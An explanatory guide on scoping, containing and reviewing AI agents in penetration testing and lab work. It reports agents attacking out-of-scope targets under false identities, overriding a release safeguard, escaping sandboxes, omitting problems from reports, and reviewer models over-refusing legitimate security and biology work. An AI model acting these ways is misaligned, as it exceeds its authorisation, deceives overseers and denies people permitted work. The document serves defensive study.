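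In a typical attack, Astra found that part of the target's software shared a name with an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainer and prepared malicious code on its own machine. AISI counted neither step as an effect outside the scope. The breach began when Astra created a false identity to approach the maintainer, and was most serious when Astra tried to deliver the code, often with a misleading description.

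Astra reached that last stage in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's own report gives the same figures, rounded to whole numbers, and 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked, but they may still be too low because many runs ended with the agent stuck creating an account.

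For the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, AISI then added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." OpenAI had published a similar comparison on 3 September, from an earlier version of the evaluation.

| Test | Usual scope | Stricter scope |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, in OpenAI's system card | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
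| Later version, all scenarios | 29.2% of runs | — |
| Later version, the ten scenarios most prone to attacks | 26 of 50 runs (52%) | 4 of 49 runs (8%) |

The figures in the two documents do not contradict each other. AISI published the later results on 28 September, after making the simulation more realistic. Astra had often been able to tell that the earlier version was a simulation. The small runs of 50 and 49 also come from scenarios AISI picked because they provoked attacks, so their rates ought to be higher than those for a full set. Two smaller differences may also matter. The system card describes its stricter instructions as disallowing internet access more explicitly but does not quote them, and it does not specify how far an attack had to get before a run counted. AISI does not report how much each change contributed to the rise from 12% to 29%.

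The 2 in 500 result is therefore a poor guide to how well a strict scope works under pressure. The later comparison is a harder test, but a small one. If the 49 runs were independent, the true rate for those ten scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The uncertainty is wider than that because AISI ran each scenario several times. Even so, a stricter scope removed most of the attacks in both versions, and in the later one the only change was one added sentence.

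The main doubt about all these figures is whether Astra would behave the same way in a real network. It sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation and gave them as a reason to attack. Anthropic saw a related pattern when it recreated its own Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

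An agent's claim that nothing is real can also be an excuse. Astra described the same targets as real and as simulated at different points in a run. It once called a 64-character code fake, claiming it had only 63 characters. Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to the same belief during a real attack. Clause 11 of the sample therefore mentions simulated systems, but AISI's added line did not, so the value of that wording is a guess.

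Good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. In OpenAI's own test, Astra ignored two out-of-scope services planted near the assigned target. In AISI's scenarios, Astra could go out of scope in a different way, on the open internet, and it often did.

### Default denial and a way to ask

No authorisation can list everything a capable agent might do. Pellworth's head of IT would not think to forbid the agent from befriending the volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software. Clause 11 of the sample therefore applies *default denial*, meaning that the agent may do only what the authorisation lists.

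AISI's results support default denial, which stops an agent from justifying an action on the grounds that nobody prohibited it. AISI's usual instructions listed permitted targets and forbidden ones but didn't cover any others. One reason Astra gave for attacking was that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI found the same habit in its staff's coding sessions, where misaligned behaviour often came from assuming that an action was allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it.

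Some agents will break the rule anyway. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes attacked a target it had itself classified as out of scope, and better wording will not fix that. But the wording still helps the reviewer recognise a breach. Under the usual instructions it was arguable whether the internet was in bounds, whereas the four attacks that remained after the line was added clearly broke the rule.

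A strict rule also has a drawback, because the agent will keep meeting harmless things that nobody listed. It needs a way to ask and someone to answer. In the ten most attack-prone scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the test software sent the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. According to the system card, the earlier version asked in 81% of runs and treated the message as permission in 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

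Souly and colleagues note that automatic messages like this are standard in software for testing agents, including AISI's own. A customer who builds on such software could easily leave the message in place. The default reply should tell the agent that nobody has approved its request and that it should continue within the authorisation or stop. Any approval should reach the reviewer separately, as a numbered amendment in a register that the agent cannot edit. Otherwise the reviewer has only the agent's account of what was approved.

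A good request names the target, the action, the expected effect and how to undo it. To use the discovered password, the agent would ask to log in to PAY-DB once, list the tables without opening them, and log out. The head of IT can answer that in a minute. A request to "explore further access" would leave the head of IT guessing what the agent might do.

If the agent asks for approval too often, the person answering may start to approve everything. Pellworth can reduce the requests by permitting classes of effect with a limit on each, as clause 4 does for temporary files. It should still require individual approval for effects that reach other people, use new credentials or are hard to reverse.

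There is some evidence that written rules about when to ask for approval make agents less likely to overstep. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy that told them when to pause for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra had far less room to improve and went from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its rate of data exfiltration rose slightly from 4.3% to 4.5%. Every task could be finished safely, so the gains may be smaller in a penetration test that has no solution.

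An agent's questions can also warn a monitor of an attack. In AISI's runs, a person who had read Astra's requests would often have known about the attack before it started. But Astra also attacked in many runs without asking, so an overseer cannot assume that an agent is behaving safely just because it has asked nothing.

The same caution applies to stop conditions. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Pellworth should therefore run the health checks in clause 9 itself and compare the agent's list of changes in clause 10 with the logs from the two hosts.

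### When the user has no right to give permission

Default denial doesn't protect against a false list of targets. If a dishonest customer enters a competitor's server under "targets", an agent that follows the authorisation will attack the competitor. A reviewer who compares the transcript with the authorisation will find no breach.

Users who authorise an attack on someone else's system are probably mistaken more often than they are lying. A company may rent its server from a hosting firm or use payroll software that a supplier runs, and its head of IT may assume that paying for the service includes the right to attack it. In the Pellworth test, the head of IT could not approve a scan of the payslip supplier's server, even by amending the authorisation, because the supplier itself would have to agree in writing.

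Authority can also be divided within one company. In another case from OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and release them straight from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch. Astra altered the release script to make an exception, then attempted the release. The user had asked for the release, but nothing in the conversation showed that they had the authority to switch off the safeguard. OpenAI's monitor again rated the action at severity 3.

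The agent is badly placed to sort this out. It usually has only the user's word, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat too readily. So someone other than the user should check the right to authorise before the session opens, and record the evidence in the authorisation:

- For each host, an entry in the company's asset register or cloud account. The company can also prove control by placing a code supplied by the testing firm on the host.
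- For any system that another organisation owns or runs, that organisation's written consent, with its own dates and limits.
- For personal data, the approval of whoever is responsible for the records, which is why the sample has a second signature.

This takes time, and a small testing firm may resent doing it for a two-host job. But the firm only needs to do it once for each authorisation, and the reviewer can then concentrate on whether the agent kept to the list. An amendment that adds a target needs the same check, because otherwise a user could get approval for two harmless hosts and add the real victim later.

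### The same document for a biology laboratory

Laboratories already divide authority this way. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees review much of the work with engineered genetic material, and many other countries have similar arrangements. Approval normally covers a particular piece of work, so an experienced scientist with access to a reduced-safeguard tier may still lack permission to run a given experiment.

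Suppose a teaching laboratory wants an agent to plan the production of a fluorescent protein in a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria. Its authorisation would need these parts:

| Part | What the authorisation lists | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The number and version of the approved protocol, and its purpose | Each step in the agent's plan with that version |
| Materials | The strain, the genetic sequence and the reagents, each with a catalogue or file number | Every item in the plan and in any draft order |
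| Quantities | The largest culture volume and the number of DNA pieces to order | The totals across all sessions |
| Personnel | The trained people who may do the work, and those who may receive the plan | The recipients of each file |
| Biosafety approval | The reference number, containment level and expiry date | The committee's own register |
| Agent's actions | Drafting and calculation only, with no orders, messages or uploads | The log of everything the agent did outside its folder |

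Quantities need to be totalled across sessions, because several orders could each stay under the limit but together exceed it. The reviewer should read the approval from the committee's register, since a number typed into a prompt doesn't prove that the committee gave approval.

Default denial works the same way. If the agent proposes a different strain because the first one grows poorly, the new strain is out of scope until the responsible scientist has asked the committee whether the change needs approval. The change may be safe, and the agent can raise it as a question, but it should not write the new strain into the plan as though someone had agreed to it.

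When an agent attacks an unlisted server, the effect appears in the network log at once, but a laboratory plan has no physical effect until a person or a machine carries it out, which may be weeks later and in another building. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the plan would produce if someone followed it, and compare that with the approval before the plan leaves the agent's folder. This takes a biologist's knowledge, but a clerk with the approved list can catch an unlisted material, an expired approval or a recipient who should not have the file.

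## Limiting what the agent can reach

A written authorisation helps a reviewer recognise a breach but can't prevent one. If Pellworth's agent tries to scan the supplier that prints the payslips, clause 3 won't stop it, but a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to PAY-WEB and PAY-DB will. *Containment* means technical limits like this one on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do.

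Containment matters more in a reduced-safeguard tier because it works without anyone reading the agent's output. A reviewer needs skill and time to decide whether an exploit is part of the assigned job, while a firewall only checks an address against a list, so it works the same way whatever the traffic contains, even if it is encrypted.

Blocked connection attempts also make good alerts. In the invented tier of 10,000 sessions, 10 of them bad, suppose the firewall blocks something in 6 of the bad sessions and in 0.5% of the legitimate ones, perhaps because of a mistyped address. That would produce about 56 alerts, 11% of them real, compared with about 7% of the scope reviewer's alerts. The firewall also stops these connections before anyone reads the alert.

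Containment does nothing about harm within the agent's permitted reach. It won't reveal a harmful function inside an exploit the tester requested, or an unsafe step in a laboratory plan. Finding these requires a reviewer who understands the material.

### Australia's guidance for test environments

*Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is the official guidance that comes closest to this situation. It covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which someone has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards to see everything it can do. It cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards. AISI's results with Astra support that advice, since a stricter scope reduced the attacks but did not end them.

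The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with a threat model, a list of the ways an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. For the Pellworth test, the lead tester might go through PT-014 clause by clause. Clause 4 allows temporary files, so the agent could fill a disk. Clause 7 allows it to read public web pages, but every request also sends data to the site. Each entry then needs a limit or a reason for not having one.

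The agency also tells organisations to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, test their emergency shutdown, and fix the weaknesses that incidents and tests expose. It applies this advice to the whole "testing harness", which includes the sandbox and the monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure around the agent.

The guidance does not cover production environments, meaning systems in everyday use. Its advice therefore fits a copy of Pellworth's payroll system better than the real one, which the client can't simply disconnect or reset.

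### Isolated execution and virtual machines

In a reduced-safeguard tier, the model runs on servers belonging to its maker or a cloud company. Software on the customer's side sends it text and carries out the commands that come back. The customer's containment applies to the machine where those commands run. The part of the software that communicates with the model, and the account key it uses, should sit outside that machine, where the agent's commands can't reach them.

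*Isolated execution* means running those commands in a sandbox that contains only the files and programs the job needs. It keeps the agent away from the tester's email, saved passwords and reports on other clients. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger sandboxes for research jobs that run code written by its models, and for software that an attacker could take over while it processes a model's output. A testing firm should likewise open the agent's files inside a sandbox, even just to read the report.

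The drawback of sandboxing the agent is mostly inconvenience, because a tool it needs may be missing or may not run with restricted permissions. The tester can check whether the sandbox has failed by leaving a decoy file outside it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so any access from the agent's session means the sandbox has failed.

Many sandboxes share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on, so a flaw in that core can let the agent escape. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own operating system. It suits exploit work, which may crash an operating system repeatedly, because the tester can replace a damaged machine with a saved copy.

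Virtual machines use more memory and are slower to start. Some malware also behaves differently when it detects one, which can mislead an analyst. The agent may control everything inside the virtual machine, so the tester has to look from outside for signs of escape. These signs include unfamiliar processes on the host computer and repeated crashes of the software that runs the virtual machine.

### The network perimeter and its exceptions

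The *network perimeter* is the boundary that blocks traffic between the agent's machines and everything else. A separate device should enforce it, so that an agent with full control of its own machine still can't change the rules. This layer stops the agent from scanning the payslip supplier or uploading the client's password file.

The services behind the boundary need as much attention as the firewall. In September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet because DNS, the service that turns website names into addresses, was misconfigured. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its network so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

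A closed perimeter interferes with ordinary testing and blocks software updates and downloads. Testers often confirm that an exploit works by making the target connect back to them, so they need a machine inside the perimeter to receive the connection. To check that the perimeter still holds, they can run a small program inside it that regularly tries to contact an outside machine the firm owns. If an attempt succeeds, the firm learns of the gap, perhaps before the agent finds it.

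The list of *allowed destinations* sets out the few exceptions that most jobs need. PT-014 makes a generous one by letting the agent read any public page through the firm's proxy, a server that passes on web requests and records them. AISI had given its agents internet access for a good reason, to match the tools a real attacker would have. After its July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

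OpenAI has gone further and built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that agents can search and browse. A testing firm could make a much smaller version by copying manuals, vulnerability databases and approved tools to a server inside the perimeter. Pellworth's agent could then use only the tools on that server, which would also settle whether it may download a free testing tool.

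Stored pages go out of date, so they won't cover a flaw announced this morning. The agent could also attack the server that holds them. OpenAI's September guidelines for training advise developers to have red teams attack every service the model could touch, including the stored web pages, The Indian Express reported. In daily use, the most useful warning sign is a large upload to the server, which needs an explanation because a server that hands out manuals should receive short requests.

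The biology laboratory's list would include reference databases but exclude suppliers' ordering sites and the controls of laboratory machines. Searching a public database for a genetic sequence reveals the sequence to whoever runs the database, so the laboratory needs a local copy of the database to search for confidential or hazardous sequences.

### Credentials that expire

Pellworth could issue new passwords for the agent's two test accounts at 20:00 each evening and cancel them at midnight. If the agent copied a password somewhere it shouldn't, the copy would stop working at midnight too.

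GSA's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), written for US government agencies, recommends limiting both how long a powerful account can stay logged in and how long it remains valid. Its examples of how often to change a secret are after every use and every 30 days. Thirty days is far too long for an agent's password, because agents in the Hugging Face case passed credentials to one another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials between sessions. The tester should therefore also clear the agent's notes and saved files between sessions, or at least search them for passwords.

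Short-lived credentials can interrupt a long job, and someone has to be available to issue new ones. They also don't stop the agent from using someone else's password during the session. Pellworth can plant a decoy password on PAY-WEB to detect that, since any login with it would break clause 5. Other signs of failure are attempts to use one of the test accounts after midnight or from any machine other than the agent's.

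### Keeping agents apart

If a firm runs several agents, each needs its own virtual machine, folder and accounts. Otherwise one agent can use what another has found, as happened on the message board in the Hugging Face case. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's training agents may now talk only to other agents the company has authorised. OpenAI also removed shared services that agents might have been able to break into.

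Separate agents repeat each other's work. On a network of 2,000 computers, twenty agents might each spend an hour discovering the same weak password policy. The lead tester can pass findings between them, which is slower but leaves a record of who approved each transfer. If the same file or secret turns up in two sessions without an approved transfer, the separation has failed.

Agents can also signal to each other through hardware they share, and OpenAI found one way to do this in its own tests. A firm that needs complete separation would have to put each agent on its own physical computer. Most firms only need separate computers for different clients, so that no agent working for one client can learn anything about another.

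### Records that the agent cannot alter

To protect transcripts from tampering, OpenAI's September guidelines suggest write-once storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit existing ones, The Indian Express reported. The firewall and the target machines should also send their own logs to this storage. A reviewer can then compare the logs with the transcript. A connection in the firewall's log with no matching command in the transcript is a sign that something is wrong.

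An agent can damage records without intending to deceive. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a hypothetical example in their joint guidance on AI agents in everyday use. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

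These records contain working exploits and possibly the client's secrets, so a thief would want them. Storing them longer than necessary adds to the risk. PT-014 also commits the firm to deleting its evidence 30 days after the report, so the firm has to choose a write-once period that ends by then.

Anthropic's system for checking data that stays in a customer's own storage entered public beta in November, Help Net Security reported. The customer encrypts the stored conversations with its own keys. Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by the cloud provider on some platforms, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and send the customer's security team a case file that contains no prompts or responses. The customer has to investigate because no staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. The customer should keep the storage in an account the agent cannot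 access, particularly if the agent works in the same cloud.

### A shutdown that somebody has tested

OpenAI's monitoring caught the model that got out through the DNS settings in September, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run then failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

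On 9 November OpenAI announced a replacement called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
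4. If a monitoring system has told Control Room to end the job, the engine refuses the request.

Control Room blocks requests at the inference engines, and the job's own code has no part in the decision. OpenAI's research code varies from team to team and changes often, so a safeguard placed there could easily break. The inference engines are fewer and more uniform. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request, which is known as failing closed. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

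A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly reuse recent permissions to cope with the traffic. OpenAI says it is working to remove the delay. The 35 seconds are not directly comparable with the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, because they are counted from when Control Room receives the instruction, and most of the September delay came from a failed automatic stop and the confusion that followed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often false alerts have stopped jobs.

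Control Room also stops only the model, so programs the agent has already started may keep running. Suppose Pellworth's agent has launched a script that sends PAY-WEB 20 requests a second, the most PT-014 allows. The script would send 700 requests during a 35-second delay and would keep sending them after the model stopped.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so a testing firm needs its own way to stop a job. The firm should cut the agent's network connection first, since that also keeps any scripts on the agent's machine from reaching the network. Then it should disable the agent's accounts and freeze the virtual machine to preserve it as evidence. Code that the agent has left on PAY-WEB has to be dealt with separately, and Pellworth's staff may have to remove it.

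The firm can rehearse a shutdown with a harmless script that requests a test page once a second. Someone gives the order to stop and then counts the requests that still arrive. The rehearsal should include the people as well as the equipment, and the firm should repeat it whenever it changes the network. A drill on a copy of the system can also show whether a sudden stop damages the application, which is the main risk of stopping an agent halfway through an exploit.

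### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI has combined most of these layers in the environment where it trains its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Frontier models in training have no access to the live internet. They work in sandboxes with limited permissions, inside virtual machines, with further boundaries around the network and cloud accounts. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

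OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain a highly capable model, according to IT之家. The September escape exposed another gap, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. During the pause, it told teams of agents running on its most cyber-capable models to find weaknesses in the environment.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of many security findings, including previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines and hidden hardware channels between agents. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences, contributed fixes to open-source software, and resumed training on 1 October. It has set aside computing power for continuous red-teaming. It uses the results in each frontier run's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the run's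 risks.

In August, OpenAI said this had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environment. Complete physical separation from the internet would cost even more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

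Customers can copy only part of the design. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't cut every connection, because the model's commands arrive through one. The research models also pose problems that released ones may not. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training.

### Can software hold an agent that breaks software?

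Sandboxes, virtual machines and firewalls are all software, and customers choose these models because they are good at finding flaws in software. A simple calculation shows why layering these defenses helps, and why it may help less than it seems to.

Suppose an agent has to get through three barriers, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use during a job. If the flaws are independent, the chance that it gets through all three is

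*0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000*

If two of the barriers rely on the same login service, so that a single flaw there opens both, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Removing shared services can therefore help as much as adding another barrier, which helps explain why OpenAI removed so many of them.

The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents. If *p* is one agent's chance of escape, the chance that at least one of *n* agents escapes is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the message board in July, that is about 14% when *p* is 1 in 8,000 and about 95% when *p* is 1 in 400. These figures assume that the agents' chances are independent, which overstates the risk for copies of one model facing the same barriers, because they will tend to fail in the same places. However, an agent that escapes may be able to tell the others how it did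 so.

By this reasoning, a testing firm with one agent and a four-hour session has a much easier problem than OpenAI had. But its individual barriers are probably weaker, and it can't afford teams of agents to test them.

Defenders have some advantages over the agent. They can search for flaws before the job begins, with access to the source code and as much time as their budget allows. They can also remove services the job doesn't need, along with any flaws in them. Most importantly, the agent has to escape before anyone notices and stops it. A barrier that takes an hour of detectable activity to break may be enough if an alarm goes off in the first minute and the shutdown works.

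OpenAI's account of its red-teaming relies on this last advantage. Its agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They may still have found difficult routes, or routes that the monitors would have noticed. The result is therefore evidence for the containment and monitoring combined, but much weaker evidence for the containment alone.

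The red team was also made up of untrusted models, and a model could leave a gap out of its report to keep it open. OpenAI could hide some known flaws in the environment and see whether the agents report them, but it has not said whether it does. Outsiders cannot yet settle the matter either. The four organisations that OpenAI named in November as independent assessors will examine alignment, monitoring and related safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but none of the tasks described tests containment.

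The evidence justifies building the layers, but not trusting any one of them against a model of this kind. Testers should assume that an agent might escape its sandbox, and they should decide in advance what it could reach if it did. If the host computer holds no client files or passwords and has no open connection to the office network, the agent gains very little by escaping.

### A replica, a staging system and a live system

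How much containment is possible depends on where the test takes place. A *replica network* is a copy of the client's systems that the tester builds and fills with invented data. A *staging system* is the client's near-copy of its live system, where staff try out changes before release. The *live system* is the one that employees and customers use.

The settings differ mainly because a successful exploit lets the agent run commands on another machine. Once the agent controls PAY-WEB, it can act outside the sandbox and virtual machine that contain its own computer, so only a boundary around PAY-WEB can limit what it does from there.

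| Limit | Replica network | Staging system | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and virtual machine | Hold the agent, and can hold the target too | Hold the agent's machine only | Hold the agent's machine only |
| Perimeter around the target | Closed on every side | Closed, if the client can disconnect staging from email, logins and partners | Open wherever the business needs a connection |
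| Allowed destinations | The replica and stored reference pages | The staging hosts and stored reference pages | The listed hosts and stored reference pages, but the target has connections of its own |
| Credentials | Invented | Valid on staging only | Real accounts, valid for one session |
| Separation | Complete | Between agents, though developers may use the system too | Between agents, but employees and customers share the system |
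| Records | The tester controls all of them | The client controls some | The agent's actions are mixed with everyone else's |
| Shutdown | Switch off everything | Disconnect the agent and restore a backup | Disconnect the agent, keep the service running and undo its changes |

The replica is the right place to let an agent work freely because every limit still applies there. However, it may not match the real system exactly. A replica of Pellworth's payroll system would probably contain the flaws in the application's code, but it could easily lack the forgotten account or careless firewall rule that a real intruder would use.

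A staging system is more realistic, but there is also more to secure. It may hold a copy of real employees' records, which Pellworth should replace before the test. Its passwords may also work on other systems. GSA warns that attackers can take credentials from a development system and use them in production, and cites the SolarWinds compromise as an example. Before the agent starts, Pellworth should try each staging password on the live system and change any that work.

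When the agent attacks the live system, the limits on its own machine still apply, but those around the target are weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems or sensitive data. Having an agent attack a working payroll system goes against that advice. A client might still want the test, because criminals can also use capable agents and will attack the live system.

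A sensible compromise is to let the agent find the flaws and write the exploits in a replica, then have a person run the chosen exploits on the live system. The test is somewhat less realistic, and the agent won't discover anything that exists only on the live network. The client can widen the agent's role later if the first tests go well. July advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) supports this approach, recommending that organisations increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and checks improve.

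If the agent works on the live system, it needs its own account and a fixed network address, so that reviewers can tell its actions from an employee's. The joint guidance also warns against checking permissions only once, at the start, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Pellworth's systems should check permissions at each action, so that withdrawing one takes effect immediately. The IT team also needs a recent backup that it has tested by restoring it, and a way to disconnect the agent without taking payroll offline.

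OpenAI faces the same loss of containment when its staff start using a new model. Staff can give the model access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems, so the company relies more on alignment, system safeguards and real-time monitoring at that stage, IT之家 reported.

The firewall around the agent's machine stops the agent from scanning Pellworth's payslip supplier from there. But PAY-WEB sends the supplier a file every month, so an agent that controlled PAY-WEB might reach the supplier through a connection that Pellworth's firewall allows. No payslips go out between 20:00 and midnight in the second week of January, so Pellworth can close that connection during the test. It can't close connections that payroll needs at all hours, such as the one to the company's login service, so somebody has to monitor the traffic on those.

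## Choosing reviewers who can read dangerous material

Containment can't show whether an exploit does only what the tester requested, so a reviewer has to read it. The usual choice is a trusted model, which can review every session cheaply. But a trusted model may refuse to read exploit code or hazardous biology, flag all of it as dangerous, or read it without understanding what it does.

### How each failure appears in the records

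Suppose the lead tester sends each of the agent's exploits to a reviewing model, with a copy of PT-014, and asks whether anything falls outside the authorisation.

A refusal is easy to spot if the software saves the reviewer's whole reply. The record will contain a short apology, an empty answer or an error from the provider's content filter. Sometimes a different model replies, as when Opus answers in place of Fable, so the record should include the name of the model that answered.

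Partial refusals are harder to spot than outright ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to give hedged, incomplete help with the riskiest biology requests in its test. A reviewer that behaves this way might describe how an exploit gets into a system but leave out the part that copies files.

A reviewer that flags everything produces a long list of alerts with reasons like "contains exploit code". A useful alert identifies an effect and the clause it breaks, such as a login to PAY-DB with an account that clause 5 doesn't list. The tester can test for this by giving the reviewer old sessions that people have already found clean. If it flags nearly all of them, its alerts won't help people find real violations.

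Lack of skill is the hardest to detect, because the record looks like a good review. The reviewer may repeat the agent's description of the code and then approve the code. The tester should ask factual questions with known answers, such as which addresses the code contacts, which files it writes and whether it leaves anything running. A reviewer that gives different answers to the same question on different days probably doesn't understand the code.

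### A refusal is a missing review

Reviewing software often allows only two outcomes, pass or alarm. If the reviewer refuses to assess the material, a program that searches the reply for the word "breach" will pass it, while one that requires the word "approved" will raise an alarm.

Counting a reviewer's refusal as either approval or a breach is a mistake. In the hypothetical tier of 10,000 sessions, 10 of them bad, suppose the scope reviewer refuses to read 20% of both good and bad sessions. If refusals count as approval, two bad sessions pass unread, and the reviewer catches about six of the ten instead of eight. If refusals count as breaches, they add 2,000 alerts, of which only two are real, and checking them all would take 500 hours. Real models probably refuse to read the most dangerous-looking sessions more often, so counting refusals as approval would exempt those sessions from review.

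The software needs a third outcome, "not reviewed", which holds the action or deliverable until another reviewer has read it. It should also send the reviewer a harmless test item every day to confirm that the reviewer is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows why. Those filters were off, so a lack of alerts was not evidence that the conversations were harmless.

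### Refusals of legitimate security work

While responding to the July break-in, Hugging Face staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model many real attack commands and exploits. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on the company's own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. The disclosure gives no error rate for this analysis.

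Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complaining about tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument. But Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators at OpenAI, had the same trouble with OpenAI's cyber classifiers until the company gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. They call this access "crucial for our work".

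*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a larger sample of 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from permitted defensive work. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, counting evasive and deliberately vague answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of prompts for malware analysis, 43.8% for *system hardening* (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), and none for log analysis.

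Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The rate reached 50% when a prompt mentioned authorisation and also contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". This is a problem for a reviewer, because its instructions will normally quote the authorisation. When Campbell and colleagues rephrased prompts to remove the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, although some prompts might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The tester can still check for the effect by running the reviewer with and without the authorisation in its instructions.

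Misuse safeguards and scope reviews also serve different purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its contribution to an attack, its potential harm, its value to defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and its technical complexity. Those are sensible grounds for a refusal policy, but none of them shows whether Pellworth allowed a particular login.

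### Refusals of legitimate biology

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only the target protein. Benign versions used a human protein, borderline versions used proteins from dangerous organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and dual-use versions used toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026 the team ran each of the 141 prompts five times on 19 models. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that every model should refuse.

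The table gives the share of requests that five of the models refused.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

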